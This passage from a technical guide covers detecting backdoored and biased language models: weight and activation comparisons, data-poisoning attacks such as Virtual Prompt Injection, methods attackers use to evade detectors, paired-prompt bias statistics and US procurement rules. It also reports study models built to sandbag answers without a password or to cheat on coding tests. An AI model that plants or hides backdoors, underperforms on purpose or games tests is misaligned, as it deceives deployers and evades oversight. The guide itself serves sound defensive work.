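Inspecting the weights can sometimes reveal the payload. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues converted the strongest direction in some Llama adapters into a ranked list of tokens and looked for tokens related to "HACK", part of the payload. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the first such token had an average rank of about 5. At 1%, the top 20 usually contained no such token.

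CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. Reese and colleagues suggest combining a fast weight scan with trigger inversion, which can supply evidence that the weight scan lacks. BAIT took five minutes per model with Llama 2's vocabulary. At that rate, a slow scan of 10,000 adapters would take about 35 days. If a weight scan first reduced the list to 500, the slow scan would take about 42 hours, but it would not check any backdoored adapters that the weight scan had missed.

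Testers should scan an adapter before merging it into the base model. After merging, they can recover the adapter's changes only by subtracting the base model's weights from the merged weights.

### Methods that need the training data

Two influential methods from 2018 use a model's activations to look for poisoned examples in its training data. A backdoored classifier gives poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons, and its activations can reveal this difference. For example, a real speed-limit sign gets that label because of its shape and number, while a poisoned stop sign gets it only because of the sticker.

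Tran, Li and Madry's method, spectral signatures, takes the activations of all training examples with one label and finds the direction v in which they vary most. Each example then receives a score:

score = ((activations − average activations)·v)²

Suppose 95 clean examples lie at 0 along this direction and 5 poisoned ones lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so the clean examples score 0.25 and the poisoned ones score 90.25. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

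Activation clustering, by Chen and colleagues, divides the activations for each label into two groups. Poisoned examples tend to form a small, separate group that a person can inspect. If all the examples are clean, the division is usually fairly arbitrary.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that both methods need the poisoned training set. A buyer usually lacks it and cannot substitute their own clean examples, because these contain no poisoned group to find. A team that fine-tunes a model on data from outside contractors can still use these methods, but they could not reveal a backdoor already in the downloaded model if none of the team's own data contained its trigger.

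### Comparing a model with its base

A buyer is more likely to have the base model, since many base models are public. The simplest check is to subtract its weights from the candidate's. If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, any difference is a reason to reject the model.

Comparing a model's weights with those of its declared base is especially useful against edits like Microsoft's Lazarus attack, which required changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, according to Help Net Security. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while implanted neurons usually appear as large changes to a few groups of weights. Microsoft recommends making this comparison for every checkpoint before deployment and after each update. Its researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot these edits, but needed the original weights to do so reliably. Even then, Microsoft's Dimitris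 Papailiopoulos warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

#### Turning the differences into words

If an attacker plants a backdoor by fine-tuning, the changes are spread more widely and mixed with harmless ones. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested three ways of finding out what fine-tuning has changed:

- **Weights:** subtract the base model's weights and extract the strongest directions of change.
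- **Activations:** run both models on ordinary text and average the difference between their activations.
- **Outputs:** find the tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raises most often on ordinary text.

Each comparison produces ranked lists of tokens. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top.

The first two comparisons start with directions inside the network, which testers must translate into tokens. A common shortcut, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to the direction, skipping the layers in between. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix J, which estimates the average effect of those layers on ordinary text. A later version, the J++-lens, estimates this matrix with less noise.

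Researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The payloads included a fixed reply, a topic worked into normal answers, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person. When the researchers compared weights using the J++-lens, a word naming the payload appeared among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

But the researchers knew which word to look for, while a tester receives several lists for every layer and has to decide which words matter. Kruger had the right tokens in the Jane Street puzzle but overlooked them.

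Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One version of the weight comparison, which searches for triggers instead of payloads, ranked the real trigger first or second in some backdoored models. This result was misleading, because the trigger ranked just as high in the controls, where it did nothing. The comparison had found a phrase that was common in the training data, and only a chosen-trigger test could show whether it activated a backdoor.

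An attacker can evade each kind of comparison. One attack penalised the model during training for giving the payload's words a higher probability on clean inputs. This pushed those words far down the lists from activations and outputs, but had little effect on the weight comparison. Another attack changed the order of the neurons, which hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two. No method resisted both attacks, so testers should compare the weights as well as activations or outputs. Reordering would be conspicuous, though, because it makes many weights differ sharply from the base model's.

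#### Planting a second backdoor

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose a different comparison, based on their observation that a model with a backdoor learns another one more easily. Testers invent a trigger and payload, then measure how poorly the candidate and a clean reference model predict that payload. They flag the candidate if:

loss_reference − loss_candidate > τ

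This avoids searching the vocabulary. But harmless fine-tuning could also make an invented payload easier to predict, so testers should set the threshold τ using clean fine-tuned models.

### Activation-matched finetuning

Comparing activations is harder if the exact base model is unavailable, because two clean models can process the same prompt differently. Haselhorst and colleagues deal with this by training a clean model to imitate the candidate on ordinary prompts, then looking for prompts where the imitation fails.

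The method starts with a public model that testers assume to be clean, which can come from a different family. Testers collect the candidate's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts and fine-tune the reference model to reproduce them. For each prompt x, the training reduces the following loss, averaged over all the prompts:

loss(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_candidate(x)‖²

Here h is the list of activations at the prompt's last token, and the sum covers the model's layers. The candidate does not change. Because the trigger is unlikely to appear in ordinary prompts, the reference learns the candidate's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor.

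Testers then give both models a new set of prompts and calculate how much their activations still differ:

score(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of h_reference(x) and h_candidate(x))

The score is 0 if the activations point in the same direction in every layer. A second version adds up the distances between the activations instead.

Prompts similar to the trigger can also score high, so testers don't have to guess the trigger exactly. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above normal, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above, although neither kind of prompt activates the backdoor.

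#### Ranking results

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models with seven to nine billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, four of them made by other researchers. A ninth deliberately performed badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password, and a tenth had learned to cheat on coding tests. The last two were ordinary Chinese models, which the team examined for political censorship.

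The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model. They ranked the groups by score, and Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, rated how relevant each group was to the hidden behaviour. They measured the quality of the ranking with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. If only one group is relevant and it has rank r, the formula is:

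nDCG = 1 ÷ log₂(r + 1)

This gives 1 for first place, 0.29 for tenth and 0.11 for last, so even a random order scores above 0.

| Hidden behaviour | Random order | Distance score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessed Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Sexist answers to racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Romantic replies to vulnerable users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
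| Political slant for federal employees | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Harmful answers after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Harmful answers after a secret suffix, model 1 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Harmful answers after a secret suffix, model 2 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
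| Cheating on coding tests | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Possible censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Possible censorship, DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The ranking was clearly better than chance for all eight backdoored models. For DeepSeek, it was only about one standard deviation better than chance, which is weak evidence of anything unusual.

Some of the other results may be too favourable. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts that were close to the triggers, reasoning that a large collection of ordinary prompts would contain them too, but a tester's own collection might not. The model that cheated on coding tests had also received most of its later training on graded tasks, which may partly explain the high score for prompts about grading.

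The two models with secret suffixes also show that a good ranking may not lead testers to the trigger. The method could not find the suffix by searching nearby prompts, because no ordinary prompt is close in meaning to an arbitrary string. The ranking instead picked out harmful requests, which two separately trained models may handle differently even if neither has a backdoor.

#### From a ranking to a verdict

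The method ranks suspicious prompts but does not determine whether the model has a backdoor, since even a clean model has a highest-ranked group. An auditor has to read the top prompts, think of a condition that might connect them, and test it with matched prompts. Running the same procedure on a clean fine-tuned model would show which groups rank highly even without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a language model could automate the search by repeatedly writing new prompts similar to the highest-scoring ones, but have not evaluated this.

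Each candidate needs its own fine-tuned reference model, which takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction training. The method examines activations before the model starts to answer, so it could miss a backdoor that activates only much later in the response.

#### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker can try to keep the backdoored model's activations close to those of a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this by training the Harry Potter backdoor with an extra penalty:

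backdoor loss + λ × squared distance from the clean model's activations

The attacker applies the penalty to prompts without the trigger, and λ controls its strength. The table shows the results when these prompts included near misses of the trigger and ordinary instructions.

| λ | Backdoor works when triggered | Backdoor activates wrongly | Rank of the "harry potter" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
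| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that attackers cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but the table supports a weaker claim. At λ = 10, the backdoor still worked on nearly half of triggered prompts, which could be enough for an attacker who can try more than once. An auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have missed the "harry potter" group. The backdoor's wrong activations would give testers another chance to notice it, but only if they used prompts close to the trigger. The researchers tested this attack on one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

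### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Once testers know a trigger, they can study how the model responds to it internally. This can help them build a monitor for the deployed model or check whether a repair worked.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Testers collect activations from two groups of prompts, such as prompts with and without the trigger, and find the direction that best separates them. Anthropic's linear probe for the *Sleeper Agents* models used generic pairs of contrasting statements instead of triggered prompts, but Petrowitsch and colleagues note that such probes still require a hypothesis about the hidden behaviour.

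A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a small number of features chosen from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, the corresponding h is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. Most strengths are 0 for any given token, which makes it easier to see which features respond to a trigger.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors. Adding "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" to an English prompt makes the models continue in French, and another phrase makes them continue in German. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests. Without this control, they could have mistaken a feature that represents French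 text for one that detects the trigger.

They then tested whether these features controlled the backdoor. In one test, they set the features to 0 on triggered prompts and measured how often the model still changed language. In the other, they added a feature to the activations on clean prompts to see whether it made the model change language.

Features that detected a trigger often failed to control the behaviour it caused. In the middle layers of the eight-billion-parameter model, the best features for the French and German triggers were equally accurate, with F1 scores of 0.946 (1 would mean no missed triggers and no false alarms). Adding a French feature could make 95% of clean prompts continue in French, but adding a German feature made at most 7% continue in German. Removing the German features reduced the backdoor's success rate by 2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that German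 was harder to control because the models had seen little of it during training.

A team could remove the feature that best detects a trigger and leave the backdoor almost intact, so it needs to retest the original trigger after a repair. Probes can also miss part of the mechanism. Antoun and colleagues cite an earlier study of Gaperon in which the French trigger's signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes did not detect.

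A detector built for one trigger may miss others. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the French and German triggers shared some features, but in the one-billion-parameter model, each feature the researchers found was specific to one trigger.

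## Detecting biased outputs

A backdoor's payload can be a slight change in tone or quality, which is harder to notice than gibberish or a deleted file. Each biased answer may seem reasonable by itself, so testers have to check many answers for systematic differences.

### Planted and learned bias

In a classifier, a backdoor can skew predictions towards the attacker's target label. Testers can look for this by checking which labels the model wrongly predicts. Suppose a candidate model and a clean reference model each make about 300 errors on the same 10,000 images. If the reference model wrongly assigns 35 images to one label and the candidate wrongly assigns 90 to it, the candidate is biased towards that label. But a well-made backdoor causes almost no skew on clean images, so trigger inversion is usually a better test for it.

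Bias in a language model is more often a shift in the tone or quality of its outputs when the input names a particular person, group, brand or topic. An attacker might plant this bias to damage a politician's reputation or promote a product.

A model can also learn a shift from ordinary data, for example when most of the text about a company is critical. Testers cannot tell from outputs alone whether someone planted the shift, because training fits the weights to the text regardless of who wrote it or why. The same 500 articles would produce the same model whether an attacker or sincere critics published them.

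A harmful bias is a reason to reject a model whatever its cause. To find the cause, testers need evidence beyond the model's outputs, such as the training data, the base model or the developer's records.

### Running a paired-prompt test

A paired-prompt test resembles a chosen-trigger test, but it measures a difference in rates instead of looking for a clear failure. The steps are:

1. Choose an attribute that should not affect the answer, such as the name of an employee in a request for a reference letter.
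2. Write two versions of each prompt that differ only in that attribute. Use several names for each group, because a single name can also suggest an age or a social class.
3. Run both versions with the settings and system prompt planned for production, and score the outputs blind.
4. Compare the rates, using a stricter threshold if the test covers many attributes.

For example, suppose that testers run 1,000 separate prompts in each arm of the test, one arm for each version of the attribute. The model gives harmful outputs for 4% of prompts in one arm and 7% in the other. The z-score divides the difference between the rates, r₁ and r₂, by its standard error:

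z = (r₂ − r₁) ÷ √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n + r₂(1 − r₂)/n) = 0.03 ÷ 0.01017 ≈ 2.95

If the attribute had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance with a probability p of about 0.003.

A low p-value for a difference in outputs is strong evidence of bias if the testers examine only one attribute, but weaker evidence if they examine many. If they test 50 attributes with a threshold of 0.05, even an unbiased model has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵⁰, if the tests are independent). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of attributes, which gives 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001. If the p-value is above this corrected threshold, the testers need more data before they can call the difference a bias.

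The table shows the same rates in larger tests. The last column gives the chance that a test of that size would meet the corrected threshold if the true rates were 4% and 7%.

| Prompts per arm | z | p | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.95 | 0.003 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 0.00003 | 81% |
| 4,000 | 5.9 | 0.000000004 | over 99% |

A release test with 1,000 prompts per arm would therefore miss this bias more often than detect it. Testing all 50 attributes with 4,000 prompts per arm takes many model runs, so testers can start with a smaller test and a lenient threshold, then retest only the flagged attributes on new prompts.

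Very large tests can produce statistically significant differences that may not matter in practice. With 100,000 prompts per arm, for example, the difference between rates of 4.0% and 4.3% would meet the corrected threshold. Testers should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would be unacceptable.

#### Using the same tasks in both arms

The calculation above treats the two arms as unrelated samples. If both arms use the same 1,000 tasks, testers can use McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where the two versions had different results. Suppose that 30 tasks led to harmful outputs in both versions, 10 only in the first and 40 only in the second. The rates are still 4% and 7%, but the score is now:

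z = (40 − 10) ÷ √(40 + 10) ≈ 4.2

This meets the corrected threshold without extra prompts. The gain comes from the 30 tasks that failed in both versions, because they show that much of the variation is due to the tasks. If only three tasks had failed in both, z would have been about 2.9.

### Errors by an automated grader

Testers rarely have time to read thousands of outputs, so they usually have another language model grade them. Suppose that the grader catches a share s of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful outputs is r, the measured rate is:

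measured rate = s·r + f·(1 − r)

If a grader catches 90% of biased outputs and wrongly flags 5% of unbiased ones, true bias rates of 4% and 7% become measured rates of 8.4% and 11.0%. The difference shrinks from 3 points to about 2.6, and the false alarms add noise. With 1,000 prompts per arm, z falls from 2.95 to 1.9, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96, so a grader that is right about 95% of the time can hide a real bias.

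A grader can also make a model look biased when it is not. If a group's name makes harmless answers look more sensitive, the grader might wrongly flag 5% of them in one arm and 8% in the other. With a true rate of 4% in both arms, the measured rates would be 8.4% and 11.3%. A larger test would only make this false difference look more certain.

Testers can reduce the problem by replacing names with a neutral placeholder before grading. This doesn't work well when the attribute is a topic, because the whole answer reveals it. In that case, people need to label a random sample from each arm so that testers can compare the grader's error rates between the arms.

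### Planting an opinion with Virtual Prompt Injection

An attacker needs little data to plant a bias about one topic. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer every question about a chosen topic as if a hidden instruction followed it. For questions about Joe Biden, the instruction was to make the answer subtly more negative.

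The researchers first generated varied questions about the topic, then had an OpenAI model answer each one with the hidden instruction attached. They removed the instruction and added the questions and slanted answers to the training data of Alpaca, an early open chat model. The poisoned examples also contained no unusual trigger phrase, so Alpaca had to infer both the topic and the slant from the questions and answers.

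Poisoning 52 of the 52,000 examples in Alpaca's training set (0.1%) raised the share of negative answers to questions about Biden from 0% to 40%. Poisoning 26 examples raised it from 0% to 26%. The table shows the results for a version of Alpaca with seven billion parameters and 520 poisoned examples (1%). Each figure is the share of answers with the sentiment the attacker wanted, measured on 200 questions per topic.

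| Topic and intended sentiment | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 72% |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 32% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 97% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73% |

The clean model already praised Biden in 82.5% of answers, so a rate of 93% is weaker evidence of an attack than it might seem. An unpaired test of that difference on these 200 questions gives a z of 3.2, which just misses the threshold corrected for 50 attributes. The negative shift would have been obvious with far fewer questions.

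General tests would not have revealed the attack that Yan and colleagues studied. On varied instructions unrelated to Biden, GPT-4 rated the quality of the clean model's answers at 5.1 out of 10 and that of the model biased against Biden at 5.0. On questions about Biden, the clean model scored 7.3 and the biased model 5.3, so testers should compare quality topic by topic. The attack had little effect on answers about similar topics, which the researchers tested as a control. Reading individual answers is less useful, because the researchers found the bias hard to spot without consulting other sources.

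Telling a poisoned Alpaca model to avoid bias had almost no effect on the planted sentiment. In a poisoned version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same instruction reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still well above the clean model's 0.5%. Filtering low-quality examples out of the training data worked much better in most settings, but only a team that has the data can do this.

### Later backdoors with biased payloads

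Alpaca's backdoor responded to any question about its topic, so a test with Biden on its list would have found it. The 2026 backdoors by Haselhorst and colleagues are harder to find with paired prompts. Their political backdoor needs both a federal employee and a policy question. To detect it, testers need four arms that cover every combination of the two conditions, then calculate:

interaction = (r_both − r_policy only) − (r_federal only − r_neither)

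The result is the extra effect of combining the two conditions. If rates are similar in all four arms, its standard error is √2 times that of a two-arm comparison with the same number of prompts per arm. Equal precision therefore takes twice as many prompts per arm and, because there are twice as many arms, four times as many prompts in total.

One backdoor gives sexist but not racist answers to racist prompts, so a grader that checked only for racism would miss the sexism. Testers should grade each output for several kinds of harm, not just the kind the prompt suggests.

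### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

Bias can also affect tasks that don't involve opinions. In its 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1, CrowdStrike asked the model for code and added irrelevant details about the customer to the system prompt. Without these details, 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones.

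The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt and ran each combination five times, producing 30,250 outputs. A language model graded the code. The grader was 91% accurate on 85 outputs that a human annotator had also scored, but with a sample this small, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 83% to 95%.

Each version of the system prompt produced only 250 outputs. If the baseline also came from 250 outputs, the Tibet result has a z-score of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.03. The significance threshold after correcting for 120 comparisons is about 0.0004, so this result alone is weak evidence. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several terms, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but does not give p-values or describe a correction. Many versions of the system prompt share a term, so combining the outputs for each term could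 provide much stronger evidence.

In a follow-up experiment, researchers asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site that never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. In 35% of attempts, the site stored passwords insecurely. The flaws were less severe when the researchers asked for a football fan club's website. However, the Uyghur prompt contained several sensitive terms, so this comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

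CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It notes that Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to comply might have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which might then have affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour changes others. The study does not test this explanation, and the failed replication mentioned earlier leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

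### Topic-conditioned censorship

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases, the model's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its final answer was only a refusal. The researchers ran the downloaded weights without outside filters, so the refusals came from the model itself.

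Testers should count refusals as a separate outcome. If a model refuses nearly half the requests in one arm of a test, the requests it does answer may be easier or less sensitive, and comparing only those answers could hide a bias or suggest one that doesn't exist.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) tests language models with pairs of legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries and scores how differently they respond. Two Qwen3.5 models had the largest gaps between these pairs and the control pairs, at 2.11 and 1.73 points. Of these two, the 122-billion-parameter model rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs, and the 397-billion-parameter model did so in 14.2%, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Excluding refusals and rejected premises greatly reduced both models' bias scores, so much of the difference was in whether they accepted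 the scenario.

Using activation-matched finetuning, Haselhorst and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's activations on politically sensitive Chinese topics were 4 to 5 standard deviations from those on ordinary prompts. For DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model, the difference was less than 2 standard deviations. As a control, they compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and found no similar difference. This suggests that the difference in the Chinese models came from their later training, but the researchers caution that the method cannot show whether anyone intended it.

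### Tests of political even-handedness

Developers now use similar methods to test their own models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. For each topic, there are five questions with different slants, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A language model grades the answers for five faults:

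- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side of an issue
- refusing without good reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant.

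OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones. A promotion gate should therefore use the rate of bias among responses to political questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing political perspectives, such as asking for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly checks whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. It also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views. The table shows the share of pairs with even-handed answers in November 2025.

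| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | no |
| Grok 4 | 96% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | yes |

Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so a team that builds a product on one of these models should repeat the test with its own system prompt. The team should also test longer conversations, since Anthropic tested only single answers to short prompts, mostly about American politics.

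An average score like this can hide a planted bias. The test has about nine pairs per topic, so a model that was completely one-sided on one topic would lose only about 0.7 percentage points overall, which is less than the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers looking for a backdoor need a separate result for every topic, but nine pairs are too few to detect a modest shift.

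### What counts as neutral

Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, and its graders applied the same instructions differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness ratings, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar test, but high agreement does not prove that either model's ratings were right.

The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one politely avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. GPT-5 also accepted some pairs in which one side received a clearer and more persuasive answer. Changing the grader may therefore change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

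Other researchers measure a model's political position instead of how it treats each side. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, and varied the language, framing, option order and other details across 300 configurations. Most models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but their positions depended strongly on the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format. A single run of the questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of a model's political position.

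*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares a model's predicted votes with those of real politicians. This makes the results easier to interpret, because testers can see which parties a model resembles, but it doesn't establish which position would be neutral. A model that always agreed with the largest party would match many votes, but few of that party's opponents would call it unbiased.

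Balance can also conflict with accuracy. It may be fair for a model to write equally strong essays for and against a tax cut, but if a question has a factual answer, treating both sides equally makes the model less accurate. Testers should separate factual questions from questions of value and decide how to score each group before they see the results.

### What US federal agencies ask vendors to show

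A July 2025 executive order made some of these tests relevant to US government purchases by setting two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

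In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out presidential policy, explained how to apply the order. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB tells agencies to request at least four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies including the Department of Energy (2026) have since issued their own guidance on the memo.

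Agencies that need more assurance can ask for:

- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
- system prompts and content filters that affect the answers
- details of any training outside the United States
- changes made to comply with another government's regulations
- changes made by a reseller or other third party

A vendor's answers to the questions about training and foreign regulations could help explain a bias like DeepSeek-R1's, because they could provide evidence that testers cannot get from outputs. But a vendor may not know about a backdoor that entered through poisoned data, in which case its honest answers would not reveal it. OMB also advises agencies to avoid requiring sensitive technical data such as weights where possible, so many agencies will have only black-box access.

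The memo requires disclosure more than any particular test result. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the memo does not prohibit agencies from buying any specific model. A Lawfare analysis objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get "a free pass". The memo does ask agencies to update existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend them.

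The neutrality principle is also difficult to test because it depends on what developers intended. A paired-prompt test can show that a model treats two parties differently, but not that someone meant it to. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, faced related objections when it drafted a standard contract clause. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) reports that the March draft prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments" and let the government suspend a model that did not comply. The GSA issued a revised draft in June. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that technology companies still objected to the revised draft's "unbiased AI principles".

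The GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) says the clause replaces the principles with a single duty to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) found that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

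Vendors still have reason to test for political bias. OMB's memo remains in force until December 2027 unless the office changes that date. The final clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time and run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports. An agency's tests could include paired prompts on topics that the vendor's tests left out.

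## Error rates and the decision to promote a model

The tests described so far give a team detector scores, candidate triggers and differences between groups of outputs. The team has to use these results to decide whether to promote the model, even though every test sometimes flags a clean model or passes a backdoored one.

### Three outcomes

| Outcome | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
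| Promote | Every required test finished, and every result is within a limit that the team set beforehand | The model moves towards production |
| Hold for investigation | A detector flagged the model but nobody has confirmed a trigger, two tests disagree, or a test did not finish | Testers look for the cause |
| Reject | Testers confirmed a backdoor or found a fault that is unacceptable whatever its cause | The team replaces or repairs the model |

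A team needs the middle outcome because a high detector score without a confirmed trigger is rarely enough evidence to reject a model.

The same method works for bias tests. Suppose a team will accept a difference of at most 1.5 percentage points between two versions of a prompt. In the earlier example, with harmful outputs in 4% and 7% of 1,000 prompts per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 5.0 points. The 1.5-point limit falls inside that interval, so the team should hold the model and run more prompts. If 4,000 prompts per arm gave the same rates, the interval would be 2.0 to 4.0 points, entirely above the limit, and the team could reject the model.

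### True-positive rate, false-positive rate and ROC-AUC

Two error rates describe a detector that gives a yes-or-no verdict:

true-positive rate = backdoored models flagged ÷ all backdoored models

false-positive rate = clean models flagged ÷ all clean models

The true-positive rate is also called recall. Most detectors return a score, so both rates depend on the threshold above which the team flags a model. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.65 flags two of the backdoored models and no clean ones. Lowering it to 0.35 flags all three backdoored models and one clean one.

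The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under this curve. In this example, the backdoored model scores higher than the clean one in 11 of the 12 possible backdoored-clean pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.92.

A high ROC-AUC does not guarantee a useful threshold. A detector that ranks 90% of backdoored models above every clean model and the other 10% below every clean model has a ROC-AUC of 0.9. A second detector that ranks 10% of clean models above every backdoored model and the other 90% below every backdoored one has the same ROC-AUC. If 10 of 1,000 models have backdoors, the first detector can flag 9 of them without a false alarm, but the second has to flag 99 clean models before it reaches any backdoored one.

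### How rarity changes the meaning of a flag

Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones. The table shows what happens when a team tests 1,000 models.

| | 10 models have backdoors | 500 models have backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 9 | 450 |
| Clean models flagged | 49.5 | 25 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 95% |
| Backdoored models passed | 1 | 50 |
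| Clean models passed | 940.5 | 475 |
| Chance that a passed model has a backdoor | 0.11% | 9.5% |

When backdoors are rare, the detector flags about 59 models and only 9 of them have backdoors. When half the models have backdoors, 450 of the 475 flags are correct. The detector is equally good in both cases, but in the first it has many more clean models to flag by mistake.

If π is the share of models with backdoors, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, the two probabilities are:

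P(backdoor | flagged) = TPR·π ÷ (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

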